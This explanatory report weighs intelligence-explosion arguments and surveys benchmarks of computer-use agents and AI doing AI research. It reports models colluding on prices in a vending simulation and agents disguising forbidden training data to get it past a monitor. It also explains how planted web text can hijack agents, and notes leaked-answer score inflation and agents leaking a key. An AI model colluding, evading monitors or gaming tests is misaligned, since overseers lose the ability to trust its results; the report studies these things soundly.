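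Tadepalli also objects to representing all research effort as a single number. In the simple model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the amount of research AI does per unit of computing, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. If AI only becomes more efficient at the tasks it can already do, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. If it only learns new tasks, the company has to spread the same chips over more work. An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough.

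The capability condition looks easier to meet. Its equivalent of r is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The capability figure also relies on the generous assumption that an AI model can do every research task up to its time horizon and none beyond it. METR's own success curves are much flatter than that. On the other hand, the simulations may miss one way an explosion could happen, because they would count AI that was better than any person at choosing research directions only as more efficient.

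Cunningham and colleagues examine whether today's AI already sustains its own acceleration. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the cycle to sustain itself, those points must roughly double research effort, a gain of at least 15% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, after its score had risen by 16 points. Even if that figure is right, the gain was only about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is probably too high. But the 9% is an average since early 2025, and each point probably raises productivity more now than it did then.

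Fast progress by itself doesn't show that AI is speeding up its own improvement, because companies have also been adding staff and chips. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the process to an epidemic, with a "reproduction number" for improvements. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to further improvements that add up to more than the original. The number could rise above 1 before anyone noticed an acceleration, then fall back below 1 as research got harder. If companies learn from each other, it could also be above 1 for the industry as a whole but below 1 for each company alone. A few generations of good progress wouldn't prove that the process will last, and *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) adds that checking each improvement may take more resources over time.

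### Whether experiments would hold AI back

AI research requires experiments as well as thinking, but the simple growth model leaves them out. AI researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments, and a test on a large model may need thousands of chips however clever its designer is. If the number of chips is fixed, a million extra AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to use them.

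Economists describe this with a production function, a formula for how inputs combine:

R = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is the computing available for experiments, L is the labour of human and AI researchers, and γ (gamma) is the weight given to computing. The exponent ρ (rho) sets how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is above zero, enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing. If ρ is below zero, R has a ceiling that no amount of labour can raise.

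Suppose K and L both start at 1, with equal weights and ρ at −0.2. Ten times the labour then makes research 2.8 times as productive, a thousand times the labour makes it 10 times as productive, and a million times makes it 24 times as productive. Unlimited labour would make it 32 times as productive. Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, gets a similar ceiling of about 30 with the same ρ. A 30-fold speedup would still fit a year of progress into 12 days, so a bottleneck might stop an explosion in the strict sense but leave plenty of time for a dangerous jump in ability. But if ρ is −1, unlimited labour only doubles the pace, and the objection is more or less decisive.

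In the intermediate case, where ρ is zero, adding labour always helps, but by less and less. If computing has a weight of two thirds, research effort grows with the cube root of labour, so doubling research effort takes eight times as many researchers. This divides the effective r by three, lowering Ho and Whitfill's central value for language models from 1.89 to 0.63.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace computing, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If firms respond to such a price change by shifting their spending heavily towards computing, the two inputs can probably replace each other. They report the result as an elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), which is above 1 when ρ is above zero.

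The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and computing depends on how computing is measured. It was 2.58 for raw computing, which means labour replaces it easily, but about zero for experiments close in size to the largest models, which means labour can't replace them. The largest models had grown so quickly that a near-full-size experiment became more expensive even as computing got cheaper.

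The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every firm's research computing was always a third of its training computing, and they acknowledge that both results could be wrong if the ratio changed a lot. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%, so outsiders evidently don't know the ratio well.

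Other evidence supports the objection. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the improvements that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and check. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. The team could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but all except about 2.6-fold came from changes that depend on scale. If companies stopped adding chips, improvements like these might soon stop producing gains. Epoch AI also notes that hardware and software have improved at similar rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers try more complicated ideas.

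People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that AI researchers could choose their experiments better, stop failing ones sooner and learn more from small tests. A company that could predict the behaviour of a full-size model from one a thousandth of the size could run a thousand tests with the computing power needed for one full-size test. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this doesn't change the condition for an explosion. AI would have to keep getting better at predicting large models from small ones.

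Another reply is that computing per researcher has already changed by orders of magnitude. If computing and researchers were hard to substitute for each other, one of them should have become a severe bottleneck by now. This reply works well if the objection is about raw computing, but less well if it is about the number of near-full-size experiments, which may have changed much less.

Companies can also use the revenue from better AI to buy more chips. This makes acceleration more likely, but this cycle is slower than one in software alone, because somebody has to build the chips, data centres and power stations.

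The disagreement is mostly about whether discoveries made on small models hold for large ones. Ho and Whitfill suggest that companies test this by giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much a smaller budget slows their progress.

### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, who later created the ARC tests, made a broader objection in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a surrounding culture as well as a brain, so a human brain in the body of an octopus would probably do badly. He added that people with exceptionally high IQs seldom accomplish exceptional things, which suggests that circumstances limit most people more than their brains do. Most human problem-solving ability is also stored outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions. On this view, improving the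 brain alone is not enough, because the other parts of the system have to improve with it.

Yudkowsky replied that human brains do far better than other primates' brains in a huge range of environments, including many that evolution never prepared them for. If a somewhat different brain can matter that much, a somewhat different AI might too. The example also counts against his argument, though, because people with essentially modern brains lived for tens of thousands of years before anyone built a computer.

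Chollet's objection is also weaker for AI research than for most other work, because a new model can use what civilisation has already produced. It starts with much of what people have written, a harness full of tools, and colleagues who already know how to train models. The supply of chips for experiments is the part of its environment most likely to hold it back, which leads back to the argument about computing.

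Chollet also pointed out that science already improves itself, since scientists use earlier discoveries to build better instruments and make more discoveries. Yet its progress has been steady rather than explosive, and keeping up that pace has taken ever more people and money. The β in the growth model describes this pattern. Unlike a discovery in physics, a more efficient AI model immediately adds researchers to its own field, because its owner can run more of them on the same chips. That would be enough for an explosion if r is above 1 and experiments don't slow the research down. If AI research is more like the economy as a whole, with an r of about 0.3, progress would keep slowing even if the number of researchers grew without more chips.

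## Tests of AI using computers and the internet

The argument that an AI could use computer access to get money and machines begins with an AI that can do nearly any remote job. Researchers test how close current agents are by giving them tasks ranging from two-minute desktop chores to whole freelance projects. The best agents now beat the human score on the chores, but the best model tested on the freelance projects by July 2026 produced acceptable work only about one time in six.

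### How a model operates a screen

To let a model use a computer as a person would, the harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the task. The model writes an action, such as a click at a point 412 pixels across and 230 down, or some text to type. The harness passes this to the computer as if it came from a mouse or keyboard, waits a few seconds and takes a new screenshot. Some harnesses also send a text list of the page's buttons, links and boxes. The model can then name the "Add to basket" button instead of working out where it is, though the list may leave out things drawn as pictures.

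Instead of clicking and typing, an agent can use an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that a program accepts from other programs. Through a supplier's API, an agent might order a pump seal with a single command containing the part number, quantity and address. The same order might take 20 clicks and keystrokes on the supplier's website. The API is faster and usually returns a clear message when something goes wrong, but someone has to connect the agent to it, and many old programs don't have one. Franzen reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra can work across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs without a separate connection to each.

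Models used to have trouble clicking in the right place. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding items in crowded screenshots of professional software, Astra scored 92.7% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.9%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Moving targets are still difficult because the model sees nothing between screenshots. *OSWorld 2.0*, a 2026 paper from the research group XLANG Lab, describes a travel website where a pop-up drifts across the page. The agent correctly locates the close button, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks.

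### A long task, and how errors add up

The benchmark in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 long tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one of them, the agent has to claim back an employee's travel expenses:

1. It reads the company's guide to find the right account codes and the documents it must attach.
2. It looks for receipts and tickets in the employee's email and matches them with charges on the bank's website.
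3. The form requires personal details that nobody has given the agent, so it has to find them in an earlier expense report.
4. A new email arrives while it is working and changes what it should claim.
5. Some of the evidence is inconsistent, so the agent should ask the employee, played by another AI model.
6. It fills in the form on an old-fashioned website, attaches the documents, checks everything and submits the claim.

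The benchmark's software then compares the final state of the computer with a list of checkpoints, about 27 per task on average. An agent that gets all but one right has a high partial score but fails under strict scoring. Claude Opus 4.7 gathered much of the evidence for the expense claim, but lost track of exact allowances and attachments before it submitted the form.

Opus 4.7 took an average of 318 actions per task. If each action independently has a 1% chance of an error, the chance of completing 100 actions without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the agent notices and fixes a share f of its errors, its chance of finishing n actions with no error left is (1 − 0.01 × (1 − f))ⁿ:

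| Share of errors the agent fixes | 30 actions | 100 actions | 318 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 37% | 4% |
| Half | 86% | 61% | 20% |
| 90% | 97% | 90% | 73% |

The formula is generous, because repairs take extra actions and some errors, such as paying the wrong company, may be impossible to undo. The agents in *OSWorld 2.0* also spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes and fixing them.

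Opus 4.7 fully completed 13.9% of the tasks when it took one action at a time. It would get that result if it made an error it didn't repair in about 0.6% of its actions. Tasks in the original OSWorld benchmark took roughly 30 actions on average, and the same error rate over 30 actions would give a success rate of about 83%. Leading agents scored 79–83% on those shorter tasks, so accumulated errors could explain much of the difference in scores.

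Task length doesn't fully explain why agents fail. On the long benchmark, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 completed only 20–24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. Of the tasks that take people less than half an hour, only about one in nine was also easy for agents. Agents often missed new messages, guessed when they should have asked, or failed to check the result. A moving pop-up that a person would close without thinking can stop an agent completely.

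### Desktop chores and web searches

*OSWorld* (2024) introduced 369 tasks on real desktop software, with scripts to check the results. The median task takes a person about two minutes. Computer science students who were new to the programs solved 72.4% of the tasks, and the best model at the time solved 12.2%.

In July 2025 the benchmark's maintainers released OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version that fixed more than 300 bugs in the tasks, according to gentic.news. GPT-5.4 passed the human score in early 2026 with 75.0%, up from 47.3% for GPT-5.2, DevStyleR reported. By August, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% using only the screen, and the best system of any kind had reached 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

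The human score comes from the original tasks. People might do better on the corrected ones, and office workers who use these programs every day might do better still, so agents have beaten a fairly weak human baseline. But they can clearly handle most short, well-specified desktop tasks.

WebArena, from 2023, has 812 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a site for sharing code. An agent using GPT-4 completed 14.4% of them, compared with 78.2% for people. OpenAI's Operator agent reached 58.1% in January 2025. Developers now pay more attention to longer tests, and OpenAI left WebArena out of its launch results for GPT-6 Astra.

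BrowseComp tests whether an agent can find obscure facts online. OpenAI released it in April 2025 with 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Question writers start with the answer and describe it through several clues that together fit only that answer, though each clue alone fits many others. For example, a question might ask for an engineer who patented a pump seal, taught at a school that later burned down and had a brother in parliament.

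People who had two hours per question and no help from AI found the right answer about a quarter of the time. GPT-4o with a browser scored 1.9%, and OpenAI's Deep Research agent scored 51.5%. In a June comparison by R&D World (2026), Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as several agents working together. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 91.5%, according to OpenAI.

On this kind of search, agents are far better than people, partly because they can read hundreds of pages without getting bored. But every BrowseComp question has a known answer. A buyer looking for a discontinued pump seal doesn't know whether any supplier still has one, so an agent doing that search also has to decide when to give up.

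### Tests based on paid work

OpenAI's GDPval compares models with professionals on work such as reports, spreadsheets and presentations. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. People with an average of 14 years' experience created the tasks from their own work. Epoch AI explains that another expert compares the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and chooses the better one or calls a draw.

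In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 won or drew 47% of its comparisons with professionals and GPT-5 38.8%, according to CoinGeek. In OpenAI's later results, the best model scored about 74%. This measure slightly overstates the models' performance because it counts draws as wins. If a tenth of comparisons were draws, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score 55%.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, GDPval-AA, on which Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866 points and Muse Wonder Full is second with 1,857. These are Elo ratings, like those of chess players, and a lead of nine points means Opus 5.5 should win about 51% of comparisons between the two. The ratings rank models against each other, so they don't show how often a model beats a professional.

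The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on projects that clients paid freelancers to do, including animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the 240 projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours and were worth over $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and $580 each. Human judges compare an agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a client would accept it.

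The best agent managed this on 6 of the 240 projects (2.5%) when the benchmark came out in late 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had managed it on 38 (15.8%), compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Even the better work often had obvious faults. Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring far more convincingly than earlier models had, but the prongs holding the stone still looked unprofessional.

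Each agent had up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. An agent that could do the average $580 project within that budget would save money, but someone would have to check all its work to find the one project in six that was good enough.

Andon Labs designed Vending-Bench to test whether an agent can run a vending machine business for a simulated year. The agent has to order stock, set prices and negotiate with suppliers. In the original version, from early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock, and the one person who tried it ended with $844. According to Epoch AI, Vending-Bench 2 adds complications such as dishonest suppliers and delayed deliveries, and averages the results of five runs.

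Andon Labs calculated that a good strategy in the second version could make about $63,000 a year. Gemini 3 Pro, the leader when it came out in November 2025, ended with about $5,500. In a competitive version in August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). This result isn't directly comparable with the $63,000 because competition makes it harder to earn money.

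The models in that competition could email each other and began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price, then undercut it. Price-fixing is illegal in the United States, but the benchmark ranks agents by money alone, so a high balance doesn't prove that an agent would be a good manager.

### Why a high score on chores can go with a low score on projects

The gap was still large in the summer of 2026, although it was closing:

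| Test | Early leading score | Later leading score | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, then OSWorld-Verified | 12.2% (2024) | 90.2% (August 2026) | Finish a short desktop task |
| OSWorld 2.0, strict scoring | 20.6% (June 2026) | 41.7%, with modified tasks and grading | Get everything right in a long desktop task |
| GDPval | 47% (September 2025) | About 74% | Match or beat a professional's document |
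| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (late 2025) | 15.8% (July 2026) | Complete a freelance project that a client would accept |

Part of the difference comes from how strict the scoring is. On OSWorld 2.0, an agent from the company Simular scored 73.0% with partial credit but fully completed only 28.25% of the tasks, according to Steel.dev, which keeps a leaderboard. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% with partial credit and fully completed 41.7%. GPT-6 Astra's published score of 72.6% also includes partial credit, and covers only tasks that work offline. Strict scores are more useful to an employer who needs a correct expense claim, because someone still has to find and fix the errors in a claim that is three-quarters right.

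In the June tests on OSWorld 2.0, no model shown finished any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes. But on the Remote Labor Index, longer projects are no harder for agents than shorter ones, according to the Center for AI Safety. Models can finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they struggle to transcribe music or try out a game that runs in real time. METR's time horizons, which are measured mostly on software tasks, therefore can't predict which freelance projects an agent will complete.

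Much of the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index probably comes from the different kinds of work they test. A language model can write a report directly, but an architect's floor plan and 3D model have to match each other and photographs of the building. To check that they do, an agent has to examine the drawings in specialised software, which is still one of its weaker skills.

More recent models may have narrowed the gap further. On Agents' Last Exam, which tests multi-step professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). GPT-6 Astra had scored 59.3% in September. However, only about a third of the benchmark's public tasks mainly use graphical software, so an agent can do well without being very good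 at using it.

Even a perfect score on the tests of paid work wouldn't mean that AI could do the whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are well defined and relatively self-contained. In a benchmark, an agent could be given a pump's drawings and asked for a replacement seal. A maintenance manager also has to notice that the pump needs attention, find out which drawing is out of date and persuade colleagues to stop production for the repair.

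### Graders, leaked tasks and harnesses

Programs that grade agents can reject correct work or accept incorrect work. A script may reject a correct spreadsheet because of a harmless difference in formatting. If a task asks for the shortest walking route and the script checks only the places along it, an agent could pass with a driving route. To catch such problems, the OSWorld 2.0 team had two people complete every task and searched for ways to get credit without doing the work.

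AI graders have trouble with work that is hard to inspect. The Center for AI Safety and its partner Scale Labs built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it to match human judgements of older models, which had passed 3.3% of the time. The automated judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human judges passed 6.25% and 8.33%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude. A judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model in the right program.

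Leaked tasks can raise scores without any improvement in ability. A model may have seen a public benchmark's answers in training, and an agent with web access may find them during the test. OpenAI worried about this with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, but only 39.0% on a new set of flaws from the previous three months. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The new flaws may also have been harder to exploit, so leaks may not explain the whole drop.

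Differences between harnesses make scores harder to compare. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of tasks when it took one action at a time and 18.2% when it could send several at once. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a system that lets the agent run commands and scripts on the computer as well as use the screen, whereas most of the benchmark's official results rely on the screen alone. It also uses a different AI model to play the user and help with grading. A company choosing an agent needs to know how well the model and harness work together, but a researcher measuring progress in models has to keep the harness the same. The Remote Labor Index's rise to 15.8% came from both newer models and better harnesses.

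### Leaving an agent alone on the web

An agent can cause damage while doing a task correctly. In *OSWorld 2.0*, one agent uploaded a project to a code-sharing site along with a secret access key. Another saw that the computer had about 398 MB of disk space left, downloaded 372 MB of audio and filled the disk. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra caused bad outcomes in 2.4% of an internal set of computer tasks chosen to provoke them, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a business owner might still hesitate to let Astra use the company's accounts unsupervised.

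Prompt injection is a harder problem because someone plants text to mislead the model. A supplier's page might contain a line, invisible to human visitors, telling any AI agent to send the order to another address. The model reads the page in the same context window as the owner's request, so it may obey the planted line. Developers can train models to ignore planted instructions and add filters to catch them, but neither method works every time.

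Even rare failures matter when an agent reads many pages. If it resists each planted instruction 99% of the time and meets 100 of them, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. Attackers can also practise on a public model until they find wording that works, then put the same wording on thousands of pages. The agent is unlikely to correct this error, because it has mistaken the attacker's instruction for part of its task.

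Benchmarks that use copied websites usually leave out hostile text, so an agent that scores well on them may still be unsafe on the open web. To limit the damage such text could cause, a factory owner could give the agent a browser with no saved logins, a list of trusted suppliers and a small budget. The agent could still search for a pump seal overnight, but if it found one at an unfamiliar shop, the order would have to wait for someone to come in and approve it.

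## Tests of AI doing AI research and rewriting its own code

To speed up its own improvement, AI has to be good at AI research, or at least at the parts that take the most time. Researchers have built systems that rewrite programs, including their own harnesses, and keep the versions that score better. They have also compared AI models with human experts on research problems. By October 2026, the best model got more out of each hour of experiments than the experts did. But people had chosen the problems and nearly always how to score the results, and models were still poor at judging which research was worth doing.

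### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that could rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving mathematically that the rewrite would help. Such a proof is practically impossible for a real AI system. For example, a tool for running tests might help one coding agent and confuse another, and the only way to find out is to try it.

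Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a trial. Their system starts with one simple coding agent, a language model that has a tool for running commands and another for editing files. It then repeats these steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. The odds favour agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
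2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a benchmark and proposes one new feature, such as a more precise way to edit files.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent tries 10 programming tasks. If it has lost the ability to edit code, the system discards it. Otherwise it goes on to 50 more tasks, and the most promising agents try 200 in all.
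5. The new agent joins the archive with its score, even if it did worse than its parent.

Keeping the weaker agents helps because a change that lowers the score may make a later improvement possible. The best agent's lineage included two such drops in score.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best Polyglot agent had scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks the system used for selection, so some of its apparent lead was probably luck.

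All of these gains came from changes to the harness, because the models' weights never changed. Zhang and colleagues chose the benchmarks, and the system could not alter how it picked parents or kept its archive. The team also ran a version in which the original agent made every modification, to test whether the better agents were also better at improving agents. That version's progress soon tapered off, while the full system kept improving.

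The best harness also worked with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19.0% of a set of SWE-bench tasks with the original harness and 59.5% with the evolved one. The gain was this large partly because the original was so bare. After a run of about two weeks, the final agent was roughly as good as the best human-designed open-source agent, and worse than the best commercial ones.

Later systems can change more of themselves. Hyperagents, a 2026 system, can edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rebuilds its tools while working on a task, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses which agents to develop further based partly on how well their descendants perform.

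### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, improves programs that people give it. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, a programmer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each new version. Language models propose changes, the evaluator runs the changed programs, and the best correct ones become starting points for the next round. An engineer could use AlphaEvolve to design a pump seal, for example, if a simulation could score each design for leakage and wear.

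Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on Google's own computing. It reported that a scheduling rule AlphaEvolve found for Google's data centres recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also sped up a calculation used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut the total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the calculation took up only about 5% of the training time, so speeding it up further could not have saved more than that. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists circuit design and compiler-generated code among AlphaEvolve's other targets.

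The training improvement is a case of AI helping to produce its successor, because Gemini models proposed changes to code that trains Gemini. But each such saving happens only once, and Google's engineers had to choose which calculation to improve and how to score the proposed changes.

Specifying the goal can be hard work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules needed to guide AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. A program that searches for high scores will exploit anything its user forgot to rule out. For example, if the simulation used to design a seal ignores cost, the program might propose making it from platinum.

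Other groups soon built their own versions of AlphaEvolve. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve, which are all open-source. Another, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems. It performed well with models whose weights anyone can download, so this kind of search no longer requires a leading company's private models.

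### Research under a time limit

METR's RE-Bench, from November 2024, was an early attempt to compare AI agents with experts on whole research tasks. It had seven problems, such as making training code run faster, each scored automatically. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents, which had gained much less from the extra time.

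Agents from late 2025 still had trouble with long projects. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent running GPT-5 improved on its starting method in only 1 of 15 evaluations and completed about a quarter of the sub-tasks. It managed its time badly and was overconfident about weak ideas. Yet in one run it beat the solution from a paper that a major conference had highlighted.

A low score on tests like these could come from bad ideas or bad code. To separate the two, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had the model under test describe its experiments in words. A second agent, always running Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it on a single H100 (an Nvidia data-centre chip) and reported the results. The model then designed its next experiment, and continued until it had used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total.

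The eight tasks include choosing training data and making models resist malicious prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits and used the same coding agent. For each task, they compared the models with the best human attempt:

compute multiplier = chip hours the human needed to reach a score ÷ chip hours the model needed to reach it

If the human's final score took 40 hours and the model got there in 20, the multiplier is 2.

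| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, on seven tasks | 1.68 | 0.76–3.81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 |

The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can vary enormously between tasks. Opus 5.5 also refused to do one of them. Still, its whole interval is above 1, and the human standard was demanding because it used the best attempt at each task. An average run cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for a human, including pay.

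TasteVal is relevant to the dispute over whether a shortage of chips for experiments would hold back AI research. A company whose AI chooses experiments twice as well can do the same work in half the time on the same chips. The advantage has to keep growing to sustain an acceleration, and the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

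The quality of the final results, relative to the experts' results, has grown more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no clear acceleration. The two trends can differ because research on a fixed problem usually has diminishing returns. If an expert gets 95% of the way in 20 hours and needs another 20 for the rest, a model that is only slightly better might save half the chip time.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model check 540 of the models' final submissions for originality. Most used or combined published methods, and none had a component new to the literature. None of the human submissions did either, so the tasks may have been too small for anyone to invent much.

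The best experts first measured how much results varied between runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it was more likely to mistake random variation for a real improvement.

### Automated alignment researchers

Alignment research tries to make AI models behave as people intend. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had Claude agents study how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Nine agents did a total of 800 hours of research for about $18,000. According to Anthropic, they closed 97% of the performance gap to a model trained on correct answers and did better than human researchers.

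In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, extended the approach to ten problems. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful. For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open model:

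1. An agent reads a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results.
2. It proposes a training method and writes the code.
3. A monitor, also running Opus 4.8, checks the code and rejects methods that use test data or copy a stronger model's answers.
4. The agent trains the small model for about half an hour on one chip.
5. A separate program scores the trained model, and the agent posts the result for the others.

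Here the agents changed another model's weights, but the researchers had chosen the benchmarks. The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on tests the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers.

That comparison is unfair to the 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test and revise it, whereas the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150. A fairer test of the agents compares 30 runs that each started with a human idea and 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well, so the agents had little need for human suggestions on these problems.

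They didn't explore very widely, though. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed the same published approach, in which a model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. When a second AI model rejected unoriginal proposals, the methods were more novel but not always better.

The fixes may also have made the small models worse at following precise instructions. Their scores on a test of this skill fell in all ten cases. Each drop was within the margin of error, so the capability check allowed it, but if the fixes had no real effect, all ten scores would fall by chance only about one time in a thousand.

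Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent retrained the same model to get a higher score by chance. In others, it tried to disguise forbidden training data to get it past the monitor. None of the winning methods involved cheating, but the agents made little effort to avoid detection.

Another experiment came closer to AI improving its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

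### METR's trial with programmers

In most companies, people use AI to help with their work rather than leaving it to do research alone. In early 2025, METR tested how AI affected the speed of 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks they chose from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. With AI they took 19% longer. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%.

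METR began a larger trial in August 2025 but later judged its results unreliable. More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI (METR, 2026). This probably made AI look less useful than it was. Suppose AI halves the time some tasks take and makes no difference to others. If developers keep the first kind out of the trial because they refuse to do them without AI, the trial will find no effect.

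METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, though its data are only very weak evidence of how much. We therefore can't infer much about current tools from the slowdown in the first trial. However, the programmers misjudged their own speed, which is a good reason to be cautious about surveys in which engineers estimate how much AI helps them.

### Choosing what to study

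The agents in TasteVal and the alignment study never had to decide whether a problem was worth solving. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) came closer to testing this by asking models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers produced the answer key by scoring the proposals, discussing their disagreements in pairs and revising their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers were confident and one proposal was clearly ahead.

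The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Random guessing would score 50%, and with only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents.

TASTE measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposals would succeed. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, instead gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models chose similar broad directions but fell far behind on specific approaches. But a brilliant idea that nobody else had would get a low score on this measure.

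*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found much the same in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to come up with better questions. If this is also true of AI research, companies will still need people to choose the problems. That might not slow them down much, since one person with good judgement could choose problems for hundreds of agents.

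### Large training runs and goals without a score

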